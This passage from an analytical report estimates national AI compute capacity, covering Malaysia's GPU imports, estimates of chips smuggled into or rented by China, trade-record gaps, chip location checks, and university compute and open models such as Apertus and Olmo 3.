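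A country with many H20s can serve more users than its H100-equivalents suggest, while a country with old chips may serve fewer. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Newer chips have therefore improved faster at inference than their rated speeds show.

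Poor software widens the gap between a chip's rated and real performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

A useful assessment lists the chips by model before converting them to a common unit. For training, the assessor can use H100-equivalents, assuming lower utilisation for chips with weak software. For inference, each chip's measured speed on the AI model in question is a better basis.

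### Location, ownership and use

Customs and site evidence show which chips are in a country, while ownership data show which chips its companies own. Neither shows how many chips the government could use.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 elements of AI production, from materials to services, and finds that location and ownership can differ widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam's companies are linked to one position, while activity on its territory accounts for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control.

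An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in a second and used by a company in a third. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. If it installed a server in Malaysia and rented it to a Chinese company, which US rules generally allow, the chips would appear in Malaysia's customs data but not in China's.

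Even within one country, a chip's owner and user can be different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the Trainium chips in Indiana and Mississippi as Amazon's because Amazon owns them, although Anthropic uses them.

An estimate of what a government can use should start with the machines it owns and the capacity it has reserved by contract. Chips it could seize in an emergency belong on a separate line, because the government might gain the buildings and hardware but lose the foreign engineers, software updates and spare parts that keep them running.

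### A worked estimate for Malaysia

Malaysia has a large data-centre industry but no frontier developer. It imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from January to April 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck. That implies imports of about $4.9 billion in 2024 and $11.3 billion over the sixteen months.

Some of that hardware went on to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The low estimate below subtracts China's figure and the high estimate subtracts Malaysia's. The assumed price of $20,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent includes the rest of the server.

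| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPU imports, January 2024 to April 2025 | $11.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Server exports to China | $3.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Hardware left in Malaysia | $7.5 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 190,000 | 540,000 |

World sales provide a check on the high figure. Makers had sold about 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts the growth of quarterly sales at 2.5-fold a year. If total sales grew at the same rate, they stood at about 7.5 million in April 2025. If countries other than the United States and China held 18% of these, they had about 1.35 million. With 540,000, Malaysia would have had 40% of that, which is hard to believe given the data centres in Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf.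 A quarter, or about 340,000, is a more reasonable upper limit.

The low estimate may also be too high, because some of the imports could have been ordinary graphics cards or been re-exported to countries other than China. If that was true of half the remaining hardware, Malaysia had about 95,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's purchases suggest the true number was not much lower. If half of its $4.6 billion of hardware was in Malaysia, the company had 58,000 to 115,000 H100-equivalents there, although some may have arrived after April 2025.

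A reasonable range for April 2025 is therefore 100,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents. An assessor writing in December 2026 would have to add the next twenty months of imports, which could easily exceed the earlier stock.

Even the low end of the range is three times the 33,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But to carry out such a run, Malaysia's government would need to control about that many chips, with fast connections between them. Import records are not evidence of government control or of fast connections.

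## Estimating smuggled chips and rented computing power

Customs records omit smuggled chips and do not show who uses rented ones. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Renting them is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Smuggling and renting leave different evidence, so they need separate estimates. Most of the methods come from work on China, the best-studied case.

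### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from twelve alleged cases of diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or countries that export rules forbid. The evidence comes from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean importer, and 111,000 H100-equivalents.

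The sum is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, but other smuggling has never come to light. Epoch AI corrects for both:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, although the indictment explicitly says so for only $510 million. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total by about a fifth to account for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle value for each large case leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

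Estimates of smuggled chips depend most on the share of smuggling that gets detected, which nobody can measure directly. Epoch AI's central estimate is 25%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments.

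| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These rough results use middle values. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for every uncertain input. The median was 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's main text gives 80% as the upper end of the detection rate, but a footnote gives 60%. Using 60% would raise the last row of the table to about 255,000.

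### Estimating smuggling from resale

Dealers in smuggled chips also need to find buyers. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls, so the dealers advertise, and journalists can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000 chips. Over both years, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

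Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion evidence, to get its published estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower bound is higher than in either simulation alone because averaging lets a high draw in one offset a low draw in the other. This is justified only if the errors in the two simulations are largely independent, but five of the cases appear in both, and some of the press reports may describe chips from the Supermicro case. A cautious assessor could use the full span of the separate intervals, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

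The median estimate of smuggled compute equals about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's. It is 20 times the 33,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. But the chips are spread among many owners, and Nvidia does not service them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore casts doubt on how much of this hardware is usable in large clusters.

### How much one case can change the result

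Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips comes from an audit in late 2025, in which Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it had not cleared the company, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

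The rough estimate of 610,000 falls to about 430,000 if no Megaspeed chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all 50,000 did. Newer allegations could push it higher. Grunewald cites a press report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, though it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with those cases.

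An assessor can test some smuggling allegations by comparing a country's reported chip imports with its data-centre capacity. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total, so one little-known company was probably not running all of those servers there.

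### Why Epoch AI's estimate is higher than earlier ones

The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, made an earlier estimate. CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Most of the difference from 660,000 arises because CNAS covered only 2024 and counted chips instead of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compared the estimates year by year, using ChinaTalk's figures for 2025:

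| Year and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power in 2024, measured in H100-equivalents, is 54% higher than CNAS's. About half of the difference comes from counting more chips and half from assuming a faster mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. CNAS assumes 67%, with a larger share of A100s, which have about a third of an H100's rated speed. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

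Epoch AI's range for 2024 is also much narrower, at 66,000 to 440,000 chips, compared with 17,000 to 772,000 for CNAS. CNAS drew one average sales figure and applied it to every dealer, so a high draw raised sales for all of them at once. Epoch AI let sales vary between dealers, which makes extreme totals rarer, and added the evidence on diversion.

The rough agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because they share inputs. Epoch AI took its dealer figures for 2024 from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS median as its own figure for that year. The same news also affects them. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public.

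### Comparing two countries' trade records

A legal shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. A large gap between the two records can be a sign of smuggling. In Juniewicz's figures for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in such exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

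The direction of the gap fits smuggling. US rules forbade the export of the most advanced chips to China, and since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit for US-made AI chips to leave the country. Smugglers therefore had more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

$3.2 billion would buy 80,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents at $20,000 to $40,000 each. The number could be half as large if the Chinese values reflect black-market prices, which are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Adding it to Epoch AI's 660,000 could double-count chips from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

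Trade statistics disagree for many innocent reasons, and an assessor should rule these out before calling a gap smuggling:

| Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| China records the country that made the goods, while Malaysia records their next destination. A Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore then appears only in China's figures for trade with Malaysia. | See whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to fill the gap. |
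| The two countries put the same product under different codes. | Repeat the comparison with all computer and computer-part codes combined. |
| One country leaves out goods in transit or goods from free-trade zones. | Compare the gap with earlier years and with Malaysia's other trading partners. |
| Import values include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not. | Expect a difference of a few per cent. |

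Freight cannot explain a sixfold difference, but routing through a third country could, so that is the most important explanation to test. A gap of similar size before 2022 would also count against smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia did rise in the relevant period, from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so the increase alone is not evidence of smuggling.

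Mirrored records can also miss smuggling altogether, because a shipment with the same false description in both countries leaves no gap. Malaysian officials have caught false descriptions at least twice. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 servers declared as "computer components", and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) covers a later seizure. The $12.2 million shipment equals 300 to 600 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the gap with China.

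Better evidence may come from Malaysia itself, where customs and enforcement agencies will help trace whether imported chips have left the country illegally, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

### Rented computing power

Nobody publishes a count of the compute that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The US government also lacks complete information. In August 2026 one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

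King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound comes from subtraction:

| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out | 16 million |
| Without chips set aside for leading US developers | 11 million |
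| After a closer look at smaller buyers | 9 million |

The 9 million figure therefore covers every rentable chip in the world, and Chinese companies would reach it only if no one else rented any. It is an upper limit and a poor guide to the likely amount. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from press reports of Chinese rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. It is not a strict minimum, because some of the reported deals involve data centres that may not be running yet.

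ChinaTalk instead listed known and reported data-centre projects, gave each a range of possible sizes, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered deals. It estimated about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A project that the cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, adds more uncertainty than any other project.

Individual contracts help check such lists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Reaching King's lower bound would take 18 contracts of that size.

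Data-centre power provides another check. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That half, 700 megawatts, could run 500,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power, but some of the capacity supplies ordinary servers, so the figure shows only that King's lower bound is plausible.

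ChinaTalk's full estimate for China shows how much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and renting:

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
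| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without rentals, the total is about 9% of all AI chips sold, close to the 10% share calculated from customs data. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also reached 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until they had finished. But Corvino admits that his method involves more guesswork, and that the two totals could agree by coincidence and both be wrong.

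The rows can overlap. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so one analyst may count a chip as missing while another counts it as rented.

Rented chips should count towards what a country can train. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The heavy exchange of data in training takes place between chips on the same site, and the user only needs to send instructions and receive results. For this reason, ChinaTalk is unconvincing when it says that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. An estimate should list rented chips separately, though, because a provider or its government can cut off access, and a US rule of November 2026 already restricts chip shipments to several countries that host such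 data centres.

### Location checks on chips

Chip makers could collect much better data than outsiders have. A location check would let a chip show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

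Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives its reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from another place.

Checking the locations of even a random sample of chips would help analysts estimate smuggling. Suppose a chip maker checked 1,000 of the chips it had sold to Southeast Asia and found 900 in the right country. At most about 10% of those sales could then have been diverted, give or take sampling error. Analysts would no longer have to guess the detection rate from tax evasion. The other 100 chips would need follow-up, because a chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or disconnected.

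In-person inspections provide similar evidence, but only for the day of the visit. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips as diverted. Inspections are least useful inside China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that US exporters cannot confirm the physical security of chips there or prevent others from accessing them.

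### Customer checks by cloud companies

A location check can confirm that a rented chip is where it should be, in Malaysia or Japan, but identifying its user requires customer records. In 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2024). ChinaTalk recommends that the government put this proposal into force, partly to obtain a credible figure for rentals. Nvidia already asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, but it does not publish the results.

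Each provider could report chip-hours by type of chip and by the country of the customer's ultimate parent company. This would allow a useful national estimate without customers' names. The totals would be a minimum because they would miss customers who conceal their owners or resell access.

### Small clusters in sanctioned countries

Epoch AI's estimate for China spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A small country under sanctions might be trying to obtain a few hundred or a few thousand chips, far fewer than the margin of error in any of these methods. The table lists clusters that would matter and what outsiders could see of them. The last column is a rough judgement, not a tested threshold.

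| Cluster | What it can do | Cost and power | Chance that outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Run Kimi K3 for a small group | About $1 million; 0.05 MW | Low; depends on a document or an informant |
| 1,000 H100s | Train a model with almost as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days | $20–40 million; 1.4 MW | Uncertain; fits in an ordinary data centre |
| 33,000 H100s | Train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | $0.7–1.3 billion; 46 MW | High, from trade, power and satellite evidence |

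A 5% difference for freight and insurance on China's $3.8 billion of imports would be $190 million, enough to buy 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, so trade records would not reveal a purchase of 1,000. Such a purchase would also be less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for China.

Very small deals are sometimes discovered. The smallest case on Epoch AI's list involves six chips. Kondi found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. These finds depended on sellers who talked and on published contracts, so a state that publishes no contracts would leave less evidence. They also don't show how many small deals went undiscovered.

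A lack of reports is weak evidence that a country has not secretly acquired chips. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has secretly acquired 1,000 chips. If investigators would detect such a purchase 25% of the time, a lack of reports lowers that probability only to 43%. If they would detect it 80% of the time, the probability would fall to 17%, but they are unlikely to detect a single small purchase that often.

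Offers to sell restricted chips are easier to find than evidence of deliveries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. These advertisements are good evidence that a market exists, but they do not show how many chips arrived. They also mean that some of the chips counted as smuggled to China may have since left the country.

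Renting is even harder to detect than smuggling because no hardware crosses the customer's border. Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs $3.2 to $6.5 million, a small sum in a large cloud company's accounts. Only the provider is likely to notice the rental, and only if it checks who its customers are.

Models sometimes contain clues about which chips their developers used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of these restricted chips in Chinese models. Such signs show that a developer used the chips, but not how many it had or whether it smuggled or rented them.

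For a small sanctioned state, an assessor should work out what the state could do with 32, 1,000 or 10,000 hidden chips, rather than offer a single estimate of how many it has. The assessor should then judge which of these quantities the state's money, power supply and engineers could support. If 32 chips are enough for the capability in question, the assessor should assume that the state could obtain them without anyone noticing.

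## Assessing universities and public research institutes

Universities and public research institutes publish far more about their computers, staff and results than companies or sanctioned states do, so an assessor can often work from counts instead of estimates. The harder task is deciding which of those counts are relevant to the ability to run or train a frontier model.

| Measure | What it is good evidence of | How it can mislead |
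|---|---|---|
| Chips per researcher | Capacity for everyday experiments | An average hides how many chips one team can use at once |
| Access to a public supercomputer | The largest training run a team could attempt | Other sciences share the machine |
| Publications and citations | Knowledge of the field | A cheap experiment can earn as many citations as a costly one |
| Staff who have worked on a large training run | Ability to use a big cluster well | A few departures can end it |
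| Models released | Ability to build a model of that size | Someone else may have trained the original weights |

A released model with a full technical report deserves the most weight, because its makers must have had the chips, the data and the skills at the same time.

### Chips per researcher

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take 67 years on four H100s at 40% utilisation. They could hold a mid-sized model such as GLM-5.3 Flash, but they have only a fifth of the memory that Kimi K3 needs.

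Conference papers suggest that this had changed only a little by 2025. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPUs reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Papers that used a single GPU became less common, and the A100 replaced the older V100 as the usual chip, but papers that used more than 32 GPUs remained rare. Depending on the conference, 45% to 69% of papers did not name their GPU, so the results may miss some large projects.

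University-wide averages are harder to interpret. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, mostly A100s. That is roughly 120 H100-equivalents per 1,000 users if all are A100s. The same average could describe one cluster of 350 connected GPUs or about 90 separate servers with four each, and only the cluster would be much use for training a large model. The assessor should therefore ask for the largest block of connected chips that one team can reserve, and for how long.

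A count of clusters is even less informative. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 universities run at least one cluster of their own. The paper reports the clusters' size in CPU cores, most often 1,000 to 4,999, but CPU cores are of little use for training language models.

### Access to public supercomputers

A national supercomputer can give a university team far more compute than the team's own hardware. Switzerland's Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Apertus* (2025), the first technical report on the country's open language models. Each chip is rated at about the same speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, all of Alps would supply 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Matching the estimate for GPT-5 would take about six months. A run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the lower of the two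 extrapolations for a frontier model in December 2026, would take more than four years.

In practice, a team gets only part of Alps. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage that ran on 256 of the machine's nodes. With four chips per node, that is 1,024 chips, or less than a tenth of the total.

Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to AI capacity. Alps is among the ten most powerful in the world on the standard test, but that test measures 64-bit arithmetic, not the lower precision used in AI training. The leading companies' clusters also seldom appear in the rankings.

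The assessor also has to check who can get time on the machine. In the United States, the universities with the most research activity accounted for 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. A smaller university may be eligible to use the same machines but never have used them. In Germany, twelve university clusters require outside users to submit a proposal for peer review, and ten serve only particular research groups. The assessor should give much less weight to a university's right to apply for computing time than to an allocation it has already received.

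### What non-commercial groups have built

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities jointly made five, and universities alone made one.

"Notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI selects models for the list based on technical advances, historical importance or citations. The list also leaves out the Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025. Its only two European models from that year are from France and the United Kingdom. Universities therefore made more than one substantial model in 2025, though none at the frontier.

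Three non-commercial projects have published enough detail to compare. The compute figures below follow from the training formula.

| Model | Developer | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Part of Alps |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Seattle | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,024 H100s |
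| SEA-LION v3 70B | AI Singapore | 200 billion, added to Meta's Llama | 8.4 × 10^22 | 64 H200s and 128 H100s |

Apertus is a publicly run project with a core team of 23 people. Xu and colleagues trained its models only on openly available data, which covered more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had asked to be excluded. They write that fully open models, whose developers publish the data and training software as well as the weights, still trail other open-weight models.

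Ai2 is a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of developing the method on smaller models. If the final run took the same share of Ai2's research compute as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total cost was $11 to $28 million.

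SEA-LION is an adapted model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives figures that come to about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at the same price. They imply a plausible utilisation of 31%. The paper lists only 1,350 chip-hours for a smaller SEA-LION model with 9 billion parameters, which would require the chips to run at more than twice their rated speed. Each of the eight chips used probably ran for 1,350 hours. Checking reported figures against the training formula is a quick way to catch errors of this kind.

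Ai2 also tested its model against others. The table includes Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from LLM360, which is led from a university in Abu Dhabi. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.1 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.7 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
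| GPQA (science) | 27.9 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

A large allocation of compute is weak evidence of what a public project will achieve. Apertus took nearly six times as much compute as Olmo 3 and almost twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, but its GPQA score is barely above the 25% that guessing would give. This is partly because the first version of Apertus did not reason at length before answering, while Olmo 3.1 did. The gap with Olmo was smaller before post-training, when Apertus averaged 39.7 on Ai2's mathematics tests to Olmo 3's 61.9. Apertus 1.5 has an optional reasoning mode, which raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The restrictions on data and the wide range of languages probably also reduced Apertus's performance in English somewhat.

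None of these models was close to the frontier. Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5% on GPQA in December 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60% on the Diamond version of that test in June 2024, so the lag was about 18 months. The lag was shorter in mathematics, where Olmo 3.1 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME. That was just above the 79.8% of DeepSeek-R1, which was 11 months older and behind the best closed models. These lags are approximate because testers use different settings. On the same AIME, Ai2 measured 70.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, while DeepSeek had reported 72.6%.

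Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But small models do best on narrow tests of reasoning. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, Olmo 3.1 scored 30.9%, down from its predecessor's 37.2%. A researcher who worked on the Olmo models writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were influential despite being far from the frontier, even for their size.

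Whether Ai2 will train larger models depends on its funding. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that Ai2's main funder is replacing its annual grant with funding for individual proposals, and is likely to favour applications of AI over open foundation models. Ai2's board chair told GeekWire that the board has to weigh whether trying to keep up with the technology giants is the best use of philanthropic money. Ai2 has since begun to use a new cluster funded by a $152 million project of Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation, according to GeekWire. Spent entirely on chips, that sum would buy 3,800 to 7,600 H100-equivalents, at most a quarter of what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. The $152 million also equals about a day and a half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026.

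Ai2's recent releases cover both small and large models. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, meant for research on modest hardware. A month earlier, Ai2 had published new software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

### How much compute new techniques need

Universities can also contribute techniques that others use at larger scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it takes to develop such techniques. It lists 36 pre-training techniques that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and dates each by the paper that introduced it. For each technique, it adds up the compute for every model trained for that paper, including comparison models, and separately records the total speed of the hardware.

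The experiments for the transformer (2017) took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them all in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 techniques took negligible computation. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model, although they may need many chips to do so.

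Barnett asked how many of the techniques researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on hardware at the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

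The study supports that conclusion better for the past than for the future. Among new techniques that needed more than a trivial amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. In Barnett's table, all eight techniques from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 cap, seven of them by a factor of more than 30. If the trends continue, a fixed cap will become more restrictive each year, and the median technique in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

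The hardware result is less certain because the source papers gave enough information to estimate hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 techniques. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10^22 FLOP, so their developers probably had large clusters, and the true share of techniques that could be developed under a hardware cap is likely lower than the estimate.

The count also treats all techniques as equally valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the two advances that mattered most were the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance model size and training data. The transformer could easily have been developed under the GPT-2 cap, but the main study behind the scaling laws used 10^23 FLOP, which would have exceeded it.

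Barnett notes errors in both directions. The totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real work took more compute. But researchers under a cap would economise and might turn to techniques that need less. The study also covers only pre-training techniques that the developers of open models chose to disclose.

### Whether good ideas are enough to reach the frontier

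Barnett's figures show that small groups can contribute ideas to frontier AI, but not that they can train a frontier model. FlashAttention, an academic technique that speeds up part of the transformer, took 6 × 10^20 FLOP to develop. A 10^26 FLOP training run that uses it takes about 160,000 times as much compute. A frontier developer also has to make dozens of such techniques work together, which no paper in the list required.

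A researcher with four H100s could do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Of the 36 techniques, 25 took less computation than that. But nine of those 25 are methods for training on many chips, and testing them took more hardware than four H100s. So at most 16 of the 36 techniques (44%) would have been within this researcher's reach, and fewer with the older chips that most academics have.

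Academics have actually contributed less than that. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 techniques to academic groups and the rest to companies. The seven include AdamW, a widely used method for adjusting weights, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens. Talent, time and interests matter as well as chips, so this count does not measure what academics could do with more compute.

Inventing a widely used technique is strong evidence of a university's research ability but very weak evidence that the university could train a frontier model. It is stronger evidence that a country could train one if the country also has companies or a national laboratory with a large cluster, since they can use its universities' ideas.

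### How knowledge moves between institutions

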